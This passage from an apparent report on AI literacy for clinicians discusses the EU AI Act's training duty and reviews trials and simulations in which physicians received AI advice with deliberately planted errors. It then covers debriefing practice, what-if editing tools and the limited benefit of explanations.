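Hospitals in the European Union have had a legal duty to promote AI literacy since 2 February 2025. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to anyone who provides or deploys an AI system, even if the system isn't high-risk, so it covers a hospital that only uses an LLM to draft letters. The original text, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

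The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty a binding obligation of means. A hospital must therefore try to support its doctors' AI literacy, but does not have to show that they learned anything.

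Article 4 still requires employers to consider what staff already know, where they will use the system and which people they will use it on. Giving radiologists and receptionists the same slides would be hard to justify under this requirement.

In guidance issued in May 2025, before the law changed, the European Commission expected organisations to start with a general understanding of AI and then work out what staff need to know about the systems they use, according to National Law Review. The Commission's *AI Literacy* adds that asking staff to read the instructions for use may not be enough. It is still sensible to teach the general understanding first and the specific systems afterwards.

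### Planted errors after 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate AI output critically.

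Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older LLM. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without errors and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

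Three physicians then graded each answer without knowing which group it came from. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded how often the first-choice diagnosis was right.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Estimated score on those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 62% |
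| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 62% |

After statistical adjustment, the group given advice with planted errors scored 14.0 points lower on reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points lower on first-choice diagnoses than the group given error-free advice. The last column is a rough calculation from the unadjusted scores. It assumes that both groups did equally well with correct advice, so the entire difference came from the three flawed vignettes. Physicians given the flawed advice would then have chosen the wrong diagnosis on those vignettes about 38% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the error-free group.

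About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the averages include physicians who never saw the errors. The effect on those who did see them was presumably larger.

Since the researchers assigned the errors at random, the trial is good evidence that the errors lowered the scores. These physicians were still susceptible to bad advice after twenty hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group.

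The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes it harder to tell how many physicians the errors misled. Suppose physicians would have scored 62% on the three flawed vignettes without AI. Those who saw the wrong advice and ignored it would also have scored 62%, and the other group would have been ahead only because correct advice had helped them. Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. This is probably true for some of the physicians, but the scores alone can't distinguish those who were misled from those who only lacked correct advice. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to record each physician's diagnosis before showing the recommendation, as studies of relative self-reliance do.

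The size of the drop doesn't carry over directly to hospitals either. Half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong. If an LLM were wrong in one case in 20 and physicians lost the same 23 points each time, the average loss would be only about 1.2 points, though the individual patients could still suffer serious harm. Physicians might also be less alert to errors that rare. A newer LLM should make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers planted these errors themselves, so the trial still bears on how people respond when a better model gets something wrong. (A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals on 72 AI-trained physicians.)

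### Trained doctors with and without an LLM

An earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether trained physicians do better with an LLM than without one. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified that all participants would first complete at least 10 hours of training on using ChatGPT-4o, prompting it and evaluating its output. The researchers then randomly assigned 60 physicians to use either conventional resources alone or those resources plus the LLM. Each had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and 58 finished the study.

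Physicians with the LLM scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, and time per case did not differ significantly. Both groups had taken a course, so this large benefit came from access to the LLM rather than from the training. The researchers conclude that their results underline the need for AI education, but that doesn't follow from this design, because untrained physicians might have gained just as much from the LLM.

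*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial, found that access to an LLM did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. One proposed explanation was that they didn't know how to prompt it well. Training may explain the better result in Pakistan, but the trials also differed in their participants and in the version of the LLM, and the Pakistani physicians' low score without AI left plenty of room for improvement.

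In the 60-physician trial, the LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice or not asked for it. Others may have agreed with the LLM but lost points because they wrote less in the roughly ten minutes they had per case, and the grading rewarded complete lists of evidence. If rejected advice explains much of the gap, trained physicians can rely on an LLM too little as well as too much, and a course that only encourages suspicion could make them rely on it even less.

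The 42.6% also matters for interpreting the planted-error trial. If that trial's vignettes were about equally hard, the physicians who received wrong advice still did better, at roughly 62%, than they would have done without AI. That could happen if a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis still included useful evidence or sensible next steps. But the two trials tested different groups of people, so the comparison is only a reason to include a group without AI in the next trial.

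### Medical students after a lecture

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a much shorter kind of teaching with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students attended an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then worked through a patient case in a web application, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again. They also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them.

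Diagnostic accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who had done poorly before using the chatbot benefited most. This is partly to be expected, because a low first score leaves more room to improve and less room to fall. Because every student attended the lecture, the exercise can't show whether the lecture reduced the number who got worse.

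Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But the students were rating how much the chatbot had influenced them, so a student it had led to a wrong diagnosis would be correct to give a high rating. A better test would ask students whether each change had made their answer better or worse. The results do suggest that students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, which is useful for deciding when to look for more evidence.

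Hayden and colleagues suggest that faculty lead a discussion after such practice. This seems worthwhile, because a student who has just replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one can learn a much more specific lesson than "AI makes mistakes".

### General knowledge and knowledge of one system

The best argument for general courses is that some knowledge applies to nearly every clinical AI system. A doctor who understands why most positive results can be false when a disease is rare can apply that to a sepsis score or a mammogram reader. She can also ask which patients' data a system was trained on and how well it performs at the hospital's chosen threshold. If she doesn't know the basic terms, she may not understand a system's label or onboarding session, as happened with the Model Facts label described earlier.

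*ChatGPT in Medical Education* (Nguyen, 2024) attributes automation bias partly to the lack of AI education in medical schools. If students assume that AI is always right, a course can at least correct them before they start work. It can also cover risks that a vendor has little reason to mention, such as the possible loss of clinical skill.

The habit of checking is useful with LLM assistants in particular, because nobody can list all the questions they might get wrong. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care doctor in Boston, gave WBUR an example. A test suggested that his patient had streptococcal pneumonia, and his team was ready to switch to a narrower antibiotic. He remembered that the same patient had had the same result months earlier, and wondered whether the test was still detecting the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, and it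 answered that this was possible. He read the answer closely, looked at the references and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. Later testing supported the decision. Abdulnour did not need to know the tool's error rate for this question, since he already had his own suspicion and could check the sources. (It is, of course, a success story that he chose to tell.)

Sepsis scores and image readers often give a doctor no references to check. A general course can teach her that an AI system may do badly in groups that were rare in its training data, but not that her own hospital's sepsis model, for example, misses most cases in young patients. If she doesn't know where the errors are, she can only become a little more suspicious of every result.

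A general warning may not help the selective user in the earlier example, who got 80 of 100 cases right with the AI's help, with a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 60%. Suppose the warning makes her more reluctant to change her mind, so that her RAIR falls to 60% and her RSR rises to 70%. She now gains 12 right answers from the AI instead of 14 and loses 3 instead of 4, so her total falls to 79. But if each loss does three times as much harm as each gain does good, the warning leaves her slightly better off, because her net benefit rises from 2 to 3. A lesson about where this system fails could help more. If it raised her RSR to 90% without changing her RAIR, she would get 83 right.

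Hospitals should probably use a general course to prepare clinicians for onboarding and keep it fairly short. The material on how neural networks learn seems easiest to cut, because it rarely helps with decisions about patients. Clinicians would benefit more from learning about base rates, thresholds and training populations, and from practice at checking an LLM's sources.

A randomised trial like the one proposed earlier for onboarding could also measure what a general course adds, by comparing clinicians who take one with clinicians who don't. It would need far more than 44 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 60% to 70%, the trial would need about 350 relevant cases per group. If each clinician supplied three such cases, with a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, each group would need about 165 clinicians. A medical school or hospital network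 that plans to train everyone could run a trial this large by randomly choosing who takes the course first and testing both groups before the second group starts.

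## Practising with simulated patients and planted errors

A doctor who knows that an AI system makes mistakes still has to notice them while thinking about a patient. She can practise this in a simulation, where the organisers decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong. She doesn't have to wait months for a real failure, and no patient is harmed if she misses a planted error. Some simulations take 15 minutes on a web page, while others need a mannequin and people playing roles, so a hospital has to decide how much realism is worth paying for.

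### Kinds of simulation

A set of vignettes on a web page is the cheapest option. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. The physicians worked at their own computers and could expect to finish in 10 to 15 minutes. Hundreds of people can take part in this kind of exercise, so organisers can use it to measure how often participants accept wrong advice. But the organisers have already gathered the facts, so they can't test whether a doctor would have asked the right question.

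Doctors have to question a virtual patient to get the information they need. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), family doctors in Madrid talked through a headset to an LLM that played the patient. A separate AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. After a half-hour introduction, each doctor held 20 consultations of about six minutes. The researchers checked the transcripts for problems with the simulated patient, such as giving away the diagnosis, and flagged 16 of the 260 consultations.

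Hospitals can also add an invented patient to a practice copy of their record software to see whether staff find the facts that contradict a wrong conclusion. A mock ward adds a mannequin, monitors and colleagues. In the intensive-care study by Festor and colleagues, one researcher played the nurse, another recorded the physician's answers, and each physician spent about an hour in the simulation.

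| Format | Time and staff | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Web vignettes | 10–15 minutes for eight cases, no staff present | Whether people accept wrong advice |
| Virtual patients | About 2.5 hours for 20 consultations and an introduction, no staff present | What people ask, and whether the AI steers them |
| Practice record | 10 minutes to review each case, then a discussion with a trainer | Whether people find the contradicting facts |
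| Mock ward | About an hour for six patients, a simulation suite and two staff | Where people look, when they ask for help, and how colleagues influence them |

The researchers don't report costs in money, but they do give figures for time. A physician in the mock ward responded to two unsafe recommendations in an hour, whereas at the web study's pace she would have responded to eight to twelve wrong ones.

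Even a mock ward may leave out something important for ultrasound, because the operator produces the image that the AI system analyses. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. That is a difference of only three patients, but an exercise with stored images would not have revealed it. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, researchers have not yet run an experiment in which sonographers receive deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan.

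(Some researchers leave people out altogether. Hofmann (2026), in *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, simulated 27 computer agents with different levels of skill, certainty and trust. This can show what follows from assumptions about clinicians, but it can't test the assumptions.)

### The Imperial College study

The mock ward at Imperial College London is probably the best model for a hospital that wants to build its own. Festor and colleagues recruited 38 intensive-care physicians, and each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, rated their confidence, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. They did this once before seeing the AI's doses and again afterwards, when they also rated their agreement with those doses.

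Finally, she said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers asked this separately because a physician can prefer a different dose without thinking the AI's dose is dangerous.

Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to increase noradrenaline dramatically for a patient who already had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians could get used to the room and form some trust in the system.

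Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The 83% rises to 92% if it includes cases where physicians didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. The study's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 29% doesn't include requests for a senior opinion, so the like-for-like comparison is 83% with 29%.

Stopping a safe recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the right dose in sepsis is often unclear, and the physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely. But if they behaved the same way with a system that gave unsafe advice one time in 50, most of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. In every 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and about 284 safe ones.

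The changes physicians made to their doses were less reassuring than their decisions to stop the machine. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians had chosen, which allowed larger changes, and the weight of advice (the fraction of the gap that they closed) did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician could therefore stop the machine from giving a dose and still shift her own prescription towards it. The physicians who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which might have caught the problem in a real unit.

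Junior doctors asked for help in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. As a result, the two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of the unsafe recommendations, 94% and 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that some systems may be suitable for junior doctors only when senior advice is available. The simulation couldn't test how well this works at night, when the senior doctor may be asleep or busy.

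In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The researchers think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented these switches, but they didn't test one.

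### What the eye tracking adds

Physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. After the AI's recommended doses appeared, they looked at its screen about 37% more when the doses were unsafe than when they were safe. They did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back more to the chart, monitor or mannequin.

Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians weren't trying to work out why the advice might be unsafe. Another explanation is that the physicians had just examined the patient and remembered enough to know that the dose was absurd. A physician who remembers a high blood pressure has little reason to look at the monitor again. Failing to look back would have been more worrying if the error had been subtle.

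The eye-tracking glasses also produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians. The researchers report no evidence of bias from this loss, but only six of the 19 were senior. Judging by the published percentages, about 15 of the other 19 were senior. The eye-tracking results therefore mostly describe junior doctors.

### Reasons the 83% may be too high

The unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made physicians more likely to stop them. They chose extreme doses because experts disagree about whether moderately unusual ones are wrong. As a result, the study can't show how physicians respond to a dose that is only somewhat too high, which is probably the more common mistake.

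The AI was also invented, which let the researchers give some physicians safe advice and others unsafe advice about the same patient. This made the experiment fair, but physicians couldn't learn from it where any real system fails. The physicians knew that the AI had done well on past records but had never been tested on new patients, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be of a product their hospital had bought.

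The physicians were not rushed either, with about seven minutes for each patient and no other work to do. Strong and colleagues list time pressure among the reasons clinicians accept wrong suggestions or fail to examine them properly. Having to say each time whether they would stop the AI may also have reminded the physicians to look for danger, and most wards have no alarm or form that does this.

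### Why web users followed wrong advice more often

Gaube and colleagues found much less resistance to bad advice. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones each. The published results imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from an AI system and the other half from an experienced radiologist. The supposed source did not significantly affect the participants' accuracy. Radiologists did rate the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, so people's opinion of a system was again a poor predictor of how they used it.

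The researchers call participants who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible". Among radiologists, 28% accepted both and another 28% rejected both. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of spotting each error, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by chance. The results are therefore little evidence that some radiologists are much more susceptible than others, and a hospital should not use a two-error exercise to choose staff for extra training.

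In the Madrid consultations, the assistant's mistakes were its own, not planted. It was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see its suggestions, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). Many of these doctors would probably have made the same mistake without the assistant, so the 57% figure alone overstates how much they relied on it. The assistant also ran in the background during the other 120 consultations, where doctors couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctor still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40%).

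After statistical adjustment, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion were 17 percentage points more likely to match it, but the uncertainty range runs from 3 points less likely to 37 points more likely, so chance could explain the difference. *AISIM*, a study of a diagnostic tool for radiologists and general practitioners, made a similar comparison and found a clearer effect. When the AI's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that a user's diagnosis matched the AI's were 3.8 times higher with the tool than without it.

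The Madrid assistant helped overall. After adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis in their final three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. However, the doctors couldn't consult guidelines or search the internet in either case, the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, and at least one researcher was affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

| | Mock ward | Web X-rays | Virtual consultations |
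|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38 intensive-care physicians | 265 physicians | 13 family doctors |
| Wrong advice | Extreme doses | Plausible diagnoses with supporting findings | The assistant's own errors |
| When advice appeared | After the physician's first decision | With the case | During the conversation |
| Response to wrong advice | Let 17% stand | Accepted about 50% (radiologists) or 62% (others) | First diagnosis matched 57%, compared with 40% when the advice was hidden |

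The first two studies' results probably differ mainly because the errors were of different kinds. Gaube and colleagues asked several radiologists to check that the wrong diagnoses were believable, while Festor and colleagues chose doses that most specialists would find inappropriate. Timing may matter too. Physicians in the mock ward had already committed to a dose, whereas the web participants saw a diagnosis before forming their own and could then look for signs that supported it.

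Participants also had different reasons to trust the advice. The web study described the source of its advice as performing as well as experts. The physicians in the mock ward were deciding within their own specialty, while almost half of the web participants were not radiologists. Expertise seems to help somewhat. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The web study's radiologists still accepted about half of the errors in their own field.

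The studies differed in too many ways to show that mannequins make doctors more careful. Acceptance rates depend on how obvious the planted errors are, so a hospital could get a low rate on a web page by planting absurd errors, or a high one in a mock ward by planting subtle ones.

### Building a session

The organisers should start with the failures of the system that staff will actually use. They can find these in the label, local test results, incident reports and shadow mode, where the hospital runs the system on real patients without showing staff the output. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) based its planted errors on the failures of an AI system that classifies heartbeats. The system was 98% accurate overall, but only about 70% accurate for two rare types. The researchers therefore planted more errors in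 a rare type and none in normal beats, which the system almost never got wrong.

For an LLM that writes notes or summaries, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* gives a useful list of errors. In a trial of a system that drafts notes from consultations, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported invented content. It included medications and investigations that nobody had discussed, drug allergies, weights and blood pressures. A trainer could use errors like these in a six-case session on an LLM that summarises letters before a clinic:

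| Case | The LLM's summary | What a careful doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Checks the main facts and uses it |
| 2 | Lists a drug that the patient has never taken | Compares it with the prescriptions and removes the drug |
| 3 | Correct | Checks the main facts and uses it |
| 4 | Correct, but mentions an allergy that the doctor didn't expect | Finds the allergy in an old letter and keeps it |
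| 5 | Leaves out that the patient stopped taking a blood thinner | Opens the latest letter and corrects the summary |
| 6 | Correct | Checks the main facts and uses it |

Case 4 matters because, without it, doctors could do well just by rejecting anything surprising. Case 5 is the hardest because a missing fact leaves nothing on the screen to question.

Festor and colleagues planted errors in two of six cases, and Gaube and colleagues in two of eight. Both rates are much higher than a hospital should accept from a real product. But if a system were wrong only once in 20 cases, about 74% of people would see no error in a six-case session.

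An early correct case lets people learn how the screen works before they have to judge anything. One is probably enough. The mammography experiment described earlier used ten to build up trust, which a teaching session has no reason to do. After the first case, the order should vary between participants, because colleagues talk and would otherwise learn which cases contain errors.

Someone other than the writer should check the cases. Festor and colleagues tried theirs on specialists who weren't taking part. Checking is especially important if the organisers use an LLM to draft the cases. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* found that experts often rated such cases as accurate but also frequently reported contradictions and wrong treatments. An accidental error would make the scores meaningless, because a doctor could lose marks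 for noticing it.

For each case, the organisers should record the doctor's first decision if the system allows it, what she did with the advice, and whether she asked for help. Requests for help should have their own column, because it would be unfair to count them as failures, but a doctor who asks about every case hasn't learned when to rely on the system. The organisers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error and how dangerous each error is. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which even expert reviewers agreed only moderately on the type and risk of LLM errors. Six cases are far too few to grade an individual, so the scores are best used to find errors that the whole group tends to miss.

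### The debriefing

People leave a simulation with impressions the organisers did not intend. After the six cases above, a doctor might believe that the LLM gets a third of its summaries wrong, and might expect its mistakes to be as easy to find as the ones she caught. Festor and colleagues told all their physicians afterwards that the researchers had invented the AI's advice, so that the experience would not bias the physicians' view of later systems.

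If the hospital uses the system, the trainer should also identify every planted error, state how often the real system makes that kind of mistake, point out which correct outputs participants rejected, and explain why those outputs were right. She can then ask each participant to write down how many of the next 100 real summaries they expect to contain a serious error; an answer of 33 would mean the debriefing hasn't worked.

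Participants also need to see where the contradicting evidence was, which helps them more than just being told that they missed something. In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014) took each trainee back through a practice health record after the simulated case. They showed her the trends in her patient's blood tests, then the drug doses, vital signs and ventilator settings, and pointed out useful displays she might not have known about.

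### Testing and teaching need different rules

The three studies compared above tested what physicians did with wrong advice, but none measured whether physicians got better at spotting it. Hospitals can use the same cases to test physicians or to train them, but different rules apply to each use.

In a test, participants shouldn't know how many errors to expect or get feedback until the end. In a teaching session, the trainer can stop after each case, ask people to think aloud, or let them try again. She can also warn them that there is an error and see how long they take to find it. A session can serve both purposes if the test comes first and any later test uses new cases.

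Confusing a test of whether students can spot AI errors with training to spot them can make training look better studied than it is. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked final-year students to judge ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of which were wrong. The study was a survey and included no training. But a later paper, *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, cites it as evidence that students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy "even with such training".

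### Whether practice improves detection

Practice with planted errors could plausibly help people notice later ones, and some reviewers already recommend it. A 2026 review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, advises hospitals to run simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. No published trial appears to have tested whether such practice works.

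The closest evidence comes from Stephenson and colleagues, who planted errors unrelated to AI. They created two simulated intensive-care patients in a practice copy of their hospital's record software and hid 14 safety problems in each. Each trainee had ten minutes to review one patient and then presented the case, and a researcher counted the problems the trainee had identified. A debriefing followed immediately. At least a week later, 25 of the 116 trainees reviewed the other patient.

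These 25 found about 40% of the 14 problems the first time (between five and six) and about 63% the second time (roughly nine). Recognition of wrongly dosed antibiotics rose from 21% to 48%, and recognition of excessive sedation from 22% to 47%. For 20 of the 25, more than four weeks had passed, so the benefit seems to have lasted for a while.

No randomly chosen group waited and then took the second test, so some of the improvement could have come from ordinary work in between. That work probably doesn't explain all of it, because the repeaters (mostly residents) found more problems than first-time fellows, who are further on in their training and found 49%. But repeaters also knew the second time that the record contained hidden problems, so they may have searched harder in the exercise without searching harder on the ward. The score also counted only problems found, so it didn't penalise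 false alarms.

Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues, in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, likewise report that practising risky chemotherapy orders made staff less susceptible to errors. A large share of staff remained susceptible to some of the risks afterwards, and the researchers stress that simulation is no substitute for fixing the software. The same applies to AI, so if most of a department misses the same planted error, the hospital should ask the vendor to change the system before booking more training.

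Warnings alone may achieve less than practice. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses. However, these students already gave its advice little weight, so there was little over-reliance for the warnings to correct.

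### Changing the inputs and watching the output

Clinicians can also learn about a system through what-if analysis, which means changing a patient's details and seeing what happens to the prediction. In *CarePre* (2018), an early example, a clinician could add, remove or reorder events in a patient's history, or change the time between them, and the prediction updated at once. *RetainVis* (2018) included a similar editor for the dates and medical codes of a patient's visits.

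The best test of whether this helps people catch errors is the heartbeat experiment in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*. Eleven physicians and three medical students reviewed 12 heartbeats with each of three displays. The first highlighted the parts of the beat that most influenced the AI's prediction. The second showed similar beats from the training data. The third also showed similar beats, and let the user stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the trace.

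Suppose the AI classifies a narrow beat as one of the abnormal types, and the physician suspects the narrowness is the reason. She can stretch the beat and see whether the prediction moves towards normal. If it does, the AI is behaving as she expects. If a tiny change that shouldn't matter flips the prediction, she knows not to rely on it.

| Display | Agreement with correct predictions | Agreement with wrong predictions |
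|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts | 64% | 73% |
| Similar beats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar beats and editor | 67% | 50% |

Seeing similar beats seems to have made people less willing to accept wrong predictions, and adding the editor made no further measurable difference. Participants always used the editor last, so tiredness could have hidden a benefit or practice could have created one. Many participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction wanted more information about the patient rather than rejecting it, which would often be the right response on a ward.

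Other studies have mostly asked people what they think of such tools. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) showed a dashboard to 45 health professionals and 51 patients with diabetes. Participants preferred seeing how a patient's values compared with everyone else's over seeing which factors had influenced the model. But the researchers measured participants' own perceptions of usefulness, understanding and trust, so the preference doesn't show that anyone would catch a wrong prediction.

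What-if tools can also mislead users. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) notes that a patient's measurements tend to change together, as blood pressure and heart rate often do. A user who changes only one may create a patient unlike any in the training data, and the system's output for that patient may mean very little.

A worse mistake is to assume that the change in the output shows the effect of a treatment. One health professional in that study wanted to adjust a patient's medication on the screen and see what would happen to the blood pressure. Most prediction models can't show this. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so deleting the order might well have lowered the score without making the patient any safer.

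Some users may also explore much less than others. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), screen recordings suggested that senior clinicians probed the data to test the model's logic, while junior ones mostly relied on the system's summary. Only three of the 12 clinicians recorded were junior, so this may not hold more widely. But a trainer could easily allow for it by giving people specific changes to make and asking them to predict the new output before they look.

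## What the system shows alongside each recommendation

Clinicians forget some of their training before an unusual patient arrives, so designers also put information beside each recommendation, such as a highlighted area on a scan, a reference to a guideline or a confidence rating. This information is meant to help the user judge the case at hand, but it can only do so if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong.

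The odds calculation used earlier for positive test results can measure how informative such a signal is. Suppose a green tick appears beside 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. Seeing the tick then multiplies the odds that the advice is right by 3. If the tick appears beside 85% of the wrong ones instead, it multiplies the odds by only 1.06. A doctor who finds that tick reassuring will accept more right advice and more wrong advice. Her overall accuracy may still rise because most of the advice is right, so researchers have to test a signal on wrong advice as well.

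### Explanations

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a test of image explanations that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians in 13 US states read vignettes, each with a chest X-ray, about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians worked on their own for two patients and saw an AI model's predictions for others. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, and some clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of the predictions.

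| AI predictions | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Explanations recovered about two of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. Explanations also raised accuracy by 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians notice when a model was biased. Regulators had called for explanations partly as a safeguard against model errors. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, so many may not have known what to look for.

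Image explanations usually highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the prediction. This can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner. Highlighting is less useful when the model relies on the right area of the lung but makes the wrong diagnosis.

Later studies of highlighting have been similarly discouraging. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw highlighting. The final increase was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians gave highlighting high ratings for trust and understandability, but the researchers only surveyed them. (Explanations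 can also lower trust for a poor reason, as when radiologists in the Dutch tutorial study saw feature lists that had no connection to the predictions.)

Some studies do report that explanations improve accuracy, including *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024). However, that study only used cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made participants accept more of it, even something uninformative, would have improved their accuracy.

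Written explanations from an LLM give a doctor more to check than a highlighted patch does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short history and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without an LLM or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model.

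| Output | Radiologists' gain over no LLM | How often the LLM itself was right |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for its first choice, 80% for the whole list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

Radiologists who saw an LLM's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the LLM's errors. But the LLM was also right about one more patient in 20 when it reasoned step by step, so a radiologist who copied it every time would have scored five points higher. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience, the advantage was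 no longer statistically significant (P = 0.08).

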